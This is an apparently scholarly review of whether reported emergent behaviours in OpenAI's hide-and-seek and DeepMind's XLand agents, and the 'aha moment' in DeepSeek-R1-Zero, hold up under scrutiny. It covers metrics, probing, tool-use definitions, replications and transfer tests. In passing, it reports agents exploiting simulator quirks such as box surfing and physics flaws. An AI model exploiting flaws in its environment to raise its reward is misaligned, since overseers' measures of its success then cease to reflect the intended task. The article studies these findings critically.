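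Scores are less specific still. A flat reward can hide rapid learning on both sides, so Baker and colleagues considered rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use. A player rated $d$ points above its opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

or about 76% for a lead of 200 points. If hiders gain 200 points, they have clearly improved against the same opposition. But they may have learned to lock ramps, or they may just be building the old kind of fort faster, and the rating would be the same.

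In DeepMind's hide-and-seek test, Stooke and colleagues made 13 checkpoints of one agent play each other. The best choice of hider moved to later and later checkpoints while the best choice of seeker stayed at the earliest. The pattern then reversed several times. They suggest that the agent was picking up new strategies from other games, but it could equally have been getting better at old ones.

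Someone has to watch the games to identify the behaviours. OpenAI acknowledged this when it wrote of its agent's building ability, "From viewing its behavior, we know it has the latent skill". But people choose what to watch and readily see purposes in it. Baker and colleagues write that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". The games do show hiders changing their environment in ways that raise their reward. To test whether they do so intentionally, a researcher could take a box out of a half-finished fort and see whether the hiders fetch another or carry on with a fixed routine.

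OpenAI could also have adapted its Shelter Construction test to produce a better statistic. The test counted how many rays from the walls of the room reached a cylinder. The same program could count the rays that reach a hider, with and without the boxes. The difference would measure how much cover the boxes provide, which distinguishes a fort from three boxes in a corner. Baker and colleagues instead proposed testing the agents' skills on new tasks.

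### Tasks with a low pass mark

DeepMind's 42 hand-written tasks have names such as Object Permanence and Tool Use, and the final agent passed 36 of them. The agent only had to reach a rewarded state once to pass a task, so a pass does not prove that it has the ability the task is named after.

In the Object Permanence tasks, the agent sees a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other. It then chooses a path and loses sight of both cubes on the way. An agent can pass by remembering where its target was, but one that chooses at random will be right half the time, so it will probably pass too within a few attempts. The share of correct first choices would be much better evidence of memory. The agent also passed Stay Where You Spawn, which only requires it to do nothing.

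The agent's failure in Tool Use Climb 1 is harder to explain away. It never scored in this task, which requires using objects to reach a target on a higher floor. The slab episode fits the same description, so the agent's success with the slab apparently did not extend even to a closely related task.

### A map of the agent's internal states

Stooke and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the network. They recorded its activity at 60 random moments in each of 3,000 test episodes, for a total of 180,000 internal states. Each state is a list of numbers too long to interpret by eye, so they grouped similar states using a *Kohonen network*, a mapping method invented in the 1980s.

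The map has 900 units arranged in a disc. Each unit holds a list of numbers the same length as the agent's internal state. The training algorithm takes a recorded state, finds the unit closest to it, and moves that unit's numbers a little towards it. It also moves the numbers of nearby units, but by less. After many repetitions, neighbouring units represent similar states. The algorithm uses no information about what was happening in the game.

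Stooke and colleagues only then brought in facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding something or being rewarded. For each unit, they calculated the share of its states in which each fact was true, and they used these shares as a simple classifier. If enough of a unit's states were rewarded, the classifier labelled all of them "rewarded".

They judged the classifier by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on states where the fact is true and on states where it is false:

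$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "yes" and "no" labels, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when a fact is rarely true. If only 10% of states are rewarded, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Stooke and colleagues counted a fact as represented if balanced accuracy reached 0.8. This conventional cut-off is less demanding than it sounds. If, as before, 10% of states are rewarded, and the classifier is right for 80% of rewarded states and 80% of unrewarded ones, it correctly labels 8% of all states "rewarded" and wrongly labels another 18% "rewarded". Fewer than a third of its "rewarded" labels are then correct.

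By this standard, the network represents whether the agent is in a rewarded state, whether it is holding something and whether it is early in the episode. It does not represent the truth of every predicate in a goal with several options. Stooke and colleagues concluded that the agent mainly keeps track of the option it is pursuing.

DeepMind's researchers considered the result about reward significant because the policy never receives the reward as an input. The network must have worked it out from the camera image and the goal, but training pushed it to do so, partly through the predicate predictions. Training also penalised any difference between the estimates of two value functions, one that received the previous step's reward and one inside the agent that did not. To match the other's estimates, the one inside the agent had to infer from the image whether the agent had just been rewarded.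 The result confirms that this training worked, but it would be much more surprising in an agent trained on reward alone.

A comparison with an untrained network would also help, because even a network with random weights passes on a good deal of information about its inputs, which a classifier may be able to recover. For instance, whether the agent is holding something is nearly an input already. Baker and colleagues used such a control in one of their memory tests, but Stooke and colleagues report none for the Kohonen map.

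Even a perfect classifier would show only that the network contains information about reward, not that the agent uses it to decide what to do. The value function requires this information to make good predictions, so it could be present for that purpose without affecting the policy. The classifier may also be detecting something that accompanies reward, such as standing still. To test whether the policy uses the information, researchers could copy the internal activity from a rewarded moment into an agent that is still shuffling cubes. If the agent stopped, that would be evidence that this activity affects its behaviour.

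The map is also the main evidence for the claim that the agent can be "content". In the ramp episode, activity on the map after 10 seconds looked very similar to activity at the end of the option-switching episode, and Stooke and colleagues wrote that they recognised the pattern as a content state. This could be described more plainly as the network being in a similar state on two occasions when things were going well. In the cube puzzle they judged the agent "not content" even after it had met its goal, so the pattern is not a dependable sign of success. Single units on the map tracked facts such as reward with a balanced accuracy of just over 75%, which is useful over thousands of states but is weak support for a claim about one moment in one episode.

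### What counts as a tool

Animal researchers have argued for decades about how to define tool use, and they usually refer to a definition that Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck published in 2011. As Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) quote it in *A Tool for Every Job*, the tool must be an object in the environment that is either unattached or attached but manipulable. With its help, the user more efficiently moves or reshapes something, or alters its state, and that something can be a second object, another living thing or the user's own body. The user must also hold and manipulate the tool during or before use, and be "responsible for the proper and effective orientation of the tool".

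A seeker that drags a ramp to a fort and climbs it meets every condition, because the ramp is loose and the seeker grips it, positions it and uses it to change its own position. Box surfing also qualifies, even though it depends on a quirk of the simulator, because the seeker holds the box throughout. But the locked ramp that the seeker climbs to reach the box isn't a tool for that seeker, because the seeker has neither held nor positioned it. Similarly, a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on rocky ground is not using a tool, according to Oxford University Press's blog.

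Forts, the best-known result of the experiment, probably do not qualify as tool use. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, explain that researchers usually don't count nest building as tool use because the animal isn't applying one object to another. Animal researchers have had nearly the same argument about the veined octopus, which carries coconut husks and assembles them into a shelter. The biologists who described this in 2009 called it tool use, but Crain and colleagues objected that the biologists had not tested the behaviour against the definition they alluded to. When OpenAI made the arenas less varied, some hiders learned to run away using boxes as movable shields. This behaviour has a better claim to being tool use than fort building does, and it resembles the way orangutans hide behind branches.

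The slab is a borderline case. The agent held it beforehand and then used it to change its own position, but the slab landed at a useful angle by luck. Whether the agent was "responsible" for the angle depends on whether freezing the slab after a lucky throw is enough.

None of this shows how clever the agents were. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment comparing woodpecker finches that use tools in the wild with those that don't. The tool users did no better on problems about physical objects, and outperformed the others in only one general learning task. Definitions of tool use deliberately leave out what goes on in the animal's head, so meeting one is weak evidence of understanding. *Emergent Tool Use* is a fair title for OpenAI's paper if "tool use" means only that agents learned to use objects to achieve something.

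The definitions are still useful for designing tests. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* adapted a classic animal experiment into very simple simulated worlds, where reinforcement learning agents had to use a tool in several variations of the same problem. The variations help because an agent that has only memorised a sequence of movements should fail some of them.

### Insight, confusion and understanding

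Descriptions of the XLand agents also recall an old dispute about apes. In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported hanging a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees. They all jumped for it in vain. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a wooden crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, sprang from it and tore the banana down. Köhler called this *insight*. *The irreconcilability of insight* recounts that he was arguing against Edward Thorndike, who held that animals solve problems by trial and error. Köhler saw signs of insight when a solution came suddenly, went straight to the goal and ran smoothly from start to finish.

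In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) repeated the problem with eleven pigeons whose training they controlled. They taught some birds to push a small box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. They then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere.

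| Training before the test | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, pecking and pushing towards a spot | 4 | All pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked |
| The same, but still inclined to jump or fly at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
| Climbing, pecking and aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one succeeded after more than 14 minutes |
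| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |

The birds' performances met Köhler's criteria for insight, but Epstein and colleagues explained them step by step through what each bird had learned. For example, a bird stopped pushing the box once the box was under the banana, because it had learned to climb on a box in that position.

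They also had an explanation for why the birds had at first "appeared to be 'confused'", looking back and forth between the box and the banana. Each object prompted a different learned behaviour, and the behaviours competed. Stooke and colleagues also call the agent confused at the start of the cube puzzle, citing its behaviour and its low value estimate. But an agent that knew exactly what to do and needed 50 seconds to do it should make the same estimate, because a reward that starts 50 seconds later and then continues is worth about 2 out of a possible 100 after discounting. The remaining evidence of confusion is the agent's shuffling, which competing learned habits could also produce.

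The pigeon experiment did not rule out that the birds understood what the box was for, so Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested this. They first repeated the basic result with two birds, which took 128 and 166 seconds. One of them had failed an earlier attempt, pushing the box around for the full 20 minutes. They then trained pigeons to push two boxes, only one of which a bird could stand on, and rewarded them equally for pushing either. A pigeon that understood why it needed a box should have chosen the one it could stand on, but the birds pushed both about equally.

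This would be a good test of the claim that the XLand agent "understands that it has found a solution". Researchers could give the agent two slabs equally familiar from training, one of them too short to reach the upper floor, and wedge each in place in turn. If the agent's value estimate rose just as much for the short slab, the rise would not depend on whether the slab was a way up. They could also copy Epstein and colleagues more directly by training some agents without slabs or without the freeze gadget. DeepMind could log everything its agents had done, whereas Köhler knew little about his chimpanzees' earlier experience with boxes. Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, have since turned the pigeon test into a touchscreen video game, in which birds learn to use barriers and portals separately and then face puzzles with new arrangements. Agents could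 take a similar test with very little adaptation.

The cube puzzle does not look like insight even by Köhler's generous criteria, since the agent kept rearranging the cubes for dozens of seconds. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* distinguishes trying things out in the world from trying them out in the head. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called animals that can do the latter "Popperian creatures", because they can reject a bad hypothesis without suffering the consequences of acting on it. In the cube puzzle, the XLand agent tested arrangements by moving the cubes. The option-switching episode comes closer to trying things out in the head, because the agent chose the sphere over the orange floor without first trying either, but DeepMind had built the comparison of options into the network.

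### "Aha moments" in a language model

A dispute in 2025 concerned whether a behaviour had emerged in training at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning directly to a *base model*, a language model trained to predict text, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had an "aha moment" during training, when it became able to reconsider what it had already written. Phrases such as "wait" often marked the change of direction.

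*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used 500 mathematics questions to test whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, already did this. The base model produced "Aha" and "wait" in a fair number of its answers. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one replication in which self-reflection appeared before training had properly begun, and another in which a model learned to correct itself without ever using the human-sounding phrases.

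Searching for words can also miss an ability that a model seldom displays. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models a flawed piece of their own reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could sometimes correct it, even partway through pre-training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a base model rarely reflected on its answers, although its internal states differed between reflective and non-reflective text. A model can therefore represent something without often using it, and the Kohonen map does not show whether an agent uses what it represents.

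By contrast, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reported an aha moment in a small model that learns from images as well as text. It listed the same result for one of three other replications of this kind. But observing reflection after training can't show where it came from without an equally careful measurement before training.

The most thorough evidence so far concerns the word "wait" rather than reflection itself. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used the word. Scores on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the cases. In OLMo-3, an openly documented model, use of the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) during a middle stage of training whose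 data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate to about 12.7. So reinforcement learning can greatly amplify the habit but seldom creates it, and DeepSeek's "emergence" was probably amplification too.

Each generation of XLand agents after the first began by imitating the one before, so the final agents could have inherited habits from earlier ones. Fort building in hide-and-seek does not raise this problem, because OpenAI's networks started with random weights.

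Kou and colleagues also tested whether models use words like "wait" in response to errors. They gave models two versions of a partial solution, identical except for an arithmetic error in one, and counted how often such a phrase followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at telling the two versions apart, but it was also more inclined to use these phrases whether or not there was an error. Counting "wait" alone would not have separated these two changes. Using another language model to identify revisions can also mislead, because Kou and colleagues found that automated judges could produce the opposite trend from human readers.

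## Do the behaviours appear again when training is repeated or changed?

Two training runs with identical rules can end differently, because the network's starting numbers, the layout of each arena and most of the early moves are random. Researchers therefore repeat a run with different *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Baker and colleagues trained the main game with three seeds and reported six stages.

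Three runs are too few to show that the stages nearly always appear. If each run had only a one in two chance of going through all of them, all three runs would still do so one time in eight. The runs in which OpenAI changed something are more informative, because they help to show what the behaviours depend on.

### Changing the arena

OpenAI made the arenas less varied in several ways while keeping the batch size the same. The first row of this table is the main game.

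| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
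| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues concluded that variety helps new strategies to emerge, even though it gives the agents more to learn. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because with random walls the agents went through all six stages even when OpenAI fixed the team size and the number and shapes of the boxes. Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also takes away the ready-made sides of a fort. A lone hider in an open arena has to close every side with boxes in 96 steps, which may be why one-player teams did worse there than larger ones. The table has no row with walls that never move, which would separate the two explanations.

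The simpler quadrant game provides some of the missing evidence. Its inner walls stay in the same place and only the doors move, yet its agents still built forts, used ramps and defended against them. Box surfing has no obvious way to begin in that game, because agents can't lock the ramp and the hiders pull it indoors instead. So the first four stages don't seem to require highly varied walls.

In most of the reduced settings, the sequence ended early but kept its order. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the order is almost logically necessary. Seekers have little use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers use them. The result with moving shields is more interesting because the hiders found a different strategy, similar to the one in the early, unbounded version of the game, where they backed away indefinitely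 behind a wall.

According to Dharna and colleagues, OpenAI's designers wanted strategies like those a human player might try, without exploits of flaws in the physics. The team worked through several variants of the environment before settling on the final one. The three runs therefore show that the stages recur in an arena OpenAI had already revised after seeing what agents did in it, but not how often the stages would appear in a newly designed game of hide-and-seek.

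### Adding food

OpenAI also rewarded hiders for food. In the fixed-food version, five pellets lie close together near the centre of the arena. Each pellet can earn the hiders an extra point per step if a hider is close enough to see it and the seekers can't see any of the hiders.

Agents in this version went through the first four stages. The amount of food they ate fell while seekers were learning to chase, rose when hiders began to build forts, levelled off when seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when hiders began to defend against ramps. This is a useful check on the stages because, unlike the distance a box has moved, it measures whether the forts worked.

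The moving-food version was harder, as the hiders had to enclose a whole square. Lengthening its sides from a sixth of the arena's to a fifth, an increase of 20%, tripled the cost to 45 billion samples, which corresponds to roughly the sixth power of the length. If that trend continued, sides of a quarter, at which the hiders ignored the food, would require about

$$45 \times \left(\frac{1/4}{1/5}\right)^6 \approx 170$$

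billion samples, more than the roughly 120 billion steps of the entire main run. Two points can't establish a trend, but the calculation suggests that the hiders may simply have needed more play. The alternative is that they were stuck with their small fort, which already earned the hiding reward. An unfinished large fort protects nobody, so there may have been no gradual route from one to the other.

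### Changing the learner

The default batch held 64,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. Halving it hardly changed the number of games agents needed to learn ramp defence. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never learned ramp defence. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the batch to a quarter doubles the noise, which was apparently enough to hide the benefit of moving a ramp long before any seeker could use it.

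OpenAI also tried a value function that received only what the agent could observe. With the same amount of computing, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps. Without information about the whole arena, the value function would have to remember a ramp locked out of sight to predict that the game would go better for the hiders.

Other changes, such as individual locks or a different minimum number of long boxes, slowed learning without stopping it. When OpenAI replaced attention with a simpler way of combining information about objects, agents needed more games to learn but slightly less time, because each game took less computation.

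The runs with separate networks also reached all six stages. They are relevant to the hiders' cooperation because training separate networks could have produced an idle hider that relied on its teammates' work. The arms race evidently developed despite this risk, although Baker and colleagues don't report how evenly those hiders shared the work.

### Rewarding novelty instead of competition

Baker and colleagues trained some agents with curiosity-type rewards, which helps show whether competition matters for using objects. They started everything in one quarter of the arena to give these agents somewhere new to go, then measured how far the agents and boxes moved.

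The result of count-based exploration depends on what the program treats as the same situation. OpenAI's program sorted each number describing the scene into one of 30 bins. The position of one box on the floor then has $30^2 = 900$ possible values. With one angle and two velocities added, there are

$$30^5 \approx 24 \text{ million}$$

and an agent can find something new at almost every step by nudging the box at slightly different speeds. It has little reason to take the box anywhere. If the count includes the agents themselves, they can collect novelty without touching a box at all. (The program also compressed the numbers before counting, so this is only a rough picture.) Easy novelty of this kind would explain why agents moved the boxes much less when the program counted more detail.

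*Random network distillation* avoids explicit counting. One network with fixed random weights turns each situation into 64 numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The agent's reward is the squared prediction error, which becomes small in situations like those common in the second network's training and stays large in unfamiliar ones. When both methods used the full description of the scene, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

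Movement isn't a fair measure for comparing these agents with hiders and seekers. An agent rewarded for new box positions is rewarded for almost exactly what is being measured, and it moved boxes the most. A hider may play better by locking a box where it stands, which counts as no movement. The versions also differ in the number of agents as well as the detail of the description, since the simplest ones had a single agent and the most detailed had up to three.

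The comparison does support the more limited claim that someone had to select the interesting features of the scene for the counting program. Baker and colleagues wrote that competition needs less supervision of this kind. That is true of the reward formula, but OpenAI also chose the objects, the actions and the preparation phase by hand. A more useful experiment would give hiders and seekers a novelty reward on top of their usual score and test whether they discovered ramps sooner.

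### How often do the later stages appear?

*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) used signals related to curiosity for a different purpose, to choose the starting layouts. In its version of the quadrant game, another learning agent, called the *teacher*, places the ramp and boxes before each game. The players still earn only the hide-and-seek score. The teacher earns reward when the players seem to have more to learn.

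One way to estimate this is to train two value functions from different random starting numbers. The teacher's reward at each step is half the difference between their predictions,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|V_1(s_t) - V_2(s_t)|$$

which should be small in situations the players know well and larger in those they don't. Another version rewards the teacher for errors in a single value function's predictions. A third trains a copy of the players' policy and rewards the teacher when the copy and the original would choose actions differently.

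The arena was 9 metres across instead of 6, with two players on each side, and every version had at least eight seeds.

| How the program chose layouts | Runs reaching ramp use | Runs reaching ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Disagreement about actions | 60% | 36% |
| Disagreement between value functions | 100% | 89% |
| Errors in value predictions | 100% | 100% |

Kanitscheider and Edwards tested all the agents on random layouts, so the better teachers' students didn't do better because they were tested on easier games. The percentages are rough because there were few runs, but the gap between 25% and 100% is too large to dismiss.

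This is the best evidence against the idea that competition under a simple rule reliably leads to the later strategies. Three quarters of the ordinary runs stopped short of ramp defence under essentially the original scoring rule. Kanitscheider and Edwards explain that agents discover a skill by first handling an object in a useful way by chance, which happens less often in a larger arena. If OpenAI's original game also had a 25% success rate, the chance of all three of its runs succeeding would have been less than 2%. The original game was therefore probably more dependable than this one, but three runs are too few to show by how much.

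### Reproductions with other training methods

Three other projects trained agents from random network weights in versions of OpenAI's environment. Mei and colleagues used the full game. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a small quadrant game in which every agent could observe everything. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a lone seeker to use a ramp to get into a room.

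| Project | Players and objects | Furthest stage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | As in OpenAI's main game | Ramp defence | At the smallest scale, 4 A100 training processors and either 1,920 simulation processes or 480 with extra graphics cards |
| Kanitscheider and Edwards | Two hiders, two seekers, two boxes, one ramp | Ramp defence, in some or all runs | About 40 million games in one run with a teacher |
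| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp | Ramp defence | Half the play that ordinary self-play needed |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | One seeker, one hider that doesn't learn, one ramp | Ramp use only | 25 million steps on one desktop computer |

None of the four reports box surfing. This is unsurprising in the quadrant games, and the lone seeker already had a ramp it could use. Mei and colleagues could have seen it, but they used ramp defence as their endpoint. At their top speed, reaching that point would take about seven hours instead of OpenAI's 34. OpenAI's agents began box surfing after nearly three times as many games, which suggests perhaps 20 hours in total. Trying to reproduce it would be well worthwhile, because this strategy surprised OpenAI most.

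Mei and colleagues tested a larger arena, with double the playing area and the same time limit. Agents still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long on the same hardware. Doubling the hardware, to more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 A100 GPUs, halved the training time in one of the two configurations and made little difference in the other. The researchers also tried to run the original experiment on existing academic training systems, but none could handle its scale, which may be one reason there are so few full reproductions.

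The 2023 project reduced the amount of play by starting many games partway through. Chen and colleagues explain why this can help with a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors, in which one player scores only by winning $n$ rounds in a row. A player choosing at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

or once in 59,049 attempts when $n$ is 10. If the player practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the practice needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of exponentially. Ramp use has a similar structure, since a seeker earns nothing until it has finished the whole sequence.

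In hide-and-seek, their program saved situations from earlier games and used them to start 70% of new ones. It favoured situations in which the two sides' value estimates were changing quickly or conflicted with each other. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the estimates should be equal and opposite once both are accurate. While seekers were learning to use the ramp, many of the selected games began with a seeker close to the wall.

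All four stages appeared, though ramp use had a modest effect. The hiders' average score fell from about 30 to 25 when seekers began using the ramp, then rose to about 40 when hiders learned to defend against it. The researchers used turning points in this score to date the stages. The five-point drop alone would be weak evidence of ramp use, but the researchers also show games in which the seeker climbs in.

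The 2021 project arranges the practice more deliberately, starting with easy cases, in which the ramp is already beside the wall and the seeker beside the ramp, and gradually moving on to harder ones. The seeker succeeded in 99.7% of tests, compared with 15.3% for a seeker that trained on random starting positions for the same number of steps. Ramp use therefore doesn't require an opponent that is also learning. In OpenAI's experiment, competition gave seekers a reason to climb, and they learned through an enormous amount of random play instead of a well-chosen order of practice.

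These four successes are less independent than they seem. Yi Wu, who co-wrote OpenAI's original paper, also co-wrote the three in this group, and Kanitscheider worked on the original too. People who have worked on an experiment know details that never reach the published description, and outsiders would have to rediscover them. The overlap doesn't cast doubt on the results.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) rebuilt the game in Unity, a different simulation engine. It reports chasing and shelter building, but under different rules. Seekers earn 0.001 points for each frame in which they see a hider, and the episode ends when a seeker touches a hider.

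The paper reports that shelters appeared 22.7 million steps earlier than in OpenAI's experiment, with about a twentieth of the batch size. The 22.7 million figure seems to come from subtracting steps from games, which would make it meaningless. OpenAI's figure for shelter building is 25 million games of 240 steps each, or six billion steps. The smaller batch doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI's small batches failed to reach ramp defence, which comes after shelter building. Still, shelter building in a different engine is some evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the details of OpenAI's simulator.

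*AgentGarten*'s comparison with OpenAI's experiment has another weakness besides its agents' prior knowledge of tools. Its counts come from a single recorded run and show when the agents reached each milestone, whereas OpenAI's show when a strategy had become common enough to change the averages over a great many games. Single runs can also be erratic. In another *AgentGarten* world, where an agent drives a loader in a quarry, the scores over four rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100.

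### XLand

DeepMind also changed its training method to find out which parts mattered, but it measured scores rather than the behaviours it had named. Stooke and colleagues scaled an agent's score in each task against the best players' scores and compared the results across many tasks. They found that every main component of the training helped, and that adapting the tasks to the agent worked much better than choosing them at random.

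This is good evidence about competence, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained without one of those components would still rearrange cubes or throw objects. An agent that reaches a pyramid by using a slab as a makeshift ramp gets the same score as one that finds an ordinary ramp and arrives at the same moment. Running the hand-written tests on each altered agent would have shown whether the behaviours depend on the training method.

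In the task with the sphere on a slope, the fifth-generation agent behaved differently from the fourth, which is the closest thing to a test of this question. At least some of the behaviour therefore changes with further training, but the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the change.

Unlike OpenAI's three runs, the agents within a generation are also not independent repeats, because a quirk of one early agent could pass to all its successors through imitation. A proper repeat would restart the whole chain from random network weights, which would be very expensive.

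DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent, which trained without the 2021 agents as teachers, comes closest to repeating the XLand training from scratch. Its results support the finding that agents experiment, at least when they have several attempts and can see their reward, but not the finding that they improvise tools, because it failed its own tool task.

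## Do the skills work outside the situations that produced them?

Even if agents learn a behaviour every time the training is repeated, they may not be able to use it for anything else. A hider might have learned to put a box wherever one is needed, or only to shut itself in before the seekers start looking, and its forts would look the same either way. To find out which, Baker and colleagues gave hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions.

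### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

Each agent is alone in every test. In four of the five, the hide-and-seek agents keep training on the new task, and the researchers compare their progress with that of two other groups, one starting from random network weights and one already trained with the count-based novelty reward. If hide-and-seek teaches anything reusable, its agents should learn faster or reach higher scores.

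| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls to the left or right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty-trained agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six connected rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to get between three rooms without doors | Slightly better than both groups |
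| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder using eight boxes | Same final score as fresh networks, but slightly slower to learn |

In Object Counting, unlike the other tests, the researchers pin the agent in place, freeze its network, and train a small classifier to predict the count from the agent's memory. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, a classifier that always answers "three" is right in 20 of 64 cases, or 31%, so only a score well above that is strong evidence that the agent's memory contains the count.

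Sequential Lock involves some real trial and error. A box locks only if it is next in the order, and the agent has to discover the order by trying. An agent that remembers which boxes have failed needs, on average,

$$\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 3$$

failed attempts to lock all four. One that picks at random among the unlocked boxes and forgets its failures needs $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$. The episode lasts only 120 steps, and a failed attempt may mean a wasted trip over a ramp. Hide-and-seek agents had a small advantage here, but it could have come from better memory, from practice with ramps or just from being good at getting around.

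Coming first in three of five tests is weak evidence that a group is better. If all three groups were equally good and luck decided each test, a given group would still come first in at least three about 21% of the time. Most of the results also come from only three training runs per group (six for Construction from Blueprint). Baker and colleagues say that the differences are "not drastic".

The most awkward result is for Shelter Construction, the closest of the five tests to building a fort. After hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, agents did slightly worse on it than agents with no prior training. The task differs from fort building in that the agent has to enclose a cylinder instead of itself, and it works in an empty room where the cylinder is too far from the outer walls to use them as sides. Even so, an agent with a general skill of closing gaps with boxes should have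 had a head start.

### Agents from before tool use

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents saved during each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. Agents from the first stage could only run and chase, yet they learned the two building tasks about as well as agents from later stages, which had experience with forts, ramps or locks.

This also helps to explain the hide-and-seek agents' small advantage in Construction from Blueprint. They apparently had whatever caused it before they learned to build, so it can't have been a building skill. It may have been something more basic, such as keeping track of where objects are while moving around them.

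Memory improved more steadily. Scores on Lock and Return rose with every stage, and sixth-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. This makes sense, because an agent in hide-and-seek often has to act on things it can no longer see.

Object Counting showed the opposite pattern. First-stage agents did extremely well, far better than any comparison group, but later agents lost the ability, so hide-and-seek training does not simply add new abilities to old ones. Baker and colleagues don't explain the loss, but they suggest that the test may depend on something unrelated to skills such as navigation and tool use, because novelty-trained agents that were better at moving boxes were worse at counting them.

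### Entangled skills, or misleading inputs?

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are *entangled*, meaning that the network has no separate routine for placing a box that it could reuse for another purpose. When a hider closes a doorway, the seekers are frozen, the preparation phase is running and there is a room to hide in, and training never required the network to separate placing the box from the rest of that situation. They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped where agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but not where they needed to reuse a skill. OpenAI also said in its announcement that the agent can't use its building skill in other contexts "when trained with a low number of samples".

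The design of the tests suggests another explanation. The hide-and-seek network takes inputs about hiders and the preparation phase, which don't apply to a task for one agent, so the researchers set them all to zero. In a real game, however, a zero for the preparation phase means that the time for building is over and the seekers are loose. The agents therefore began the building tests with an input they had previously seen only while hiding or chasing, and they may have had to unlearn an association that a fresh network never had.

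The researchers also reset the last layer of each network to random numbers before the tests. This is common when adapting a network to a new task, but it probably left an agent unable to carry out any of its old routines at first, even if they would have worked. The tests measure how quickly an agent can relearn to build rather than whether it already can.

Shelter Construction appears to be hard enough to learn that earlier training can help. Among agents trained with different novelty rewards, those that had become better at moving boxes also did better on Shelter Construction, Lock and Return, and Sequential Lock. But the most skilled of these agents had trained alone, as in the tests, and for every test except Sequential Lock the researchers had removed the ramps from their training arena to match. So practice with boxes may help when it resembles the test, which fits both explanations.

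A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat Shelter Construction with the preparation clock running and the agent's inputs identifying it as a hider, and leave the last layer alone. If hide-and-seek agents learned faster than fresh networks, the original test had hidden a skill that they could reuse. If they still learned no faster, the case for entanglement would be much stronger. OpenAI released the game and the tests, so outsiders could run the experiment.

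### More hiders, ramps and boxes

Agents did better when only the number of players or objects in the game changed. Baker and colleagues tested trained agents, without further training, in arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had encountered before. The hiders' reward fell gradually with three or four ramps instead of two, and with larger teams. Extra boxes made even less difference.

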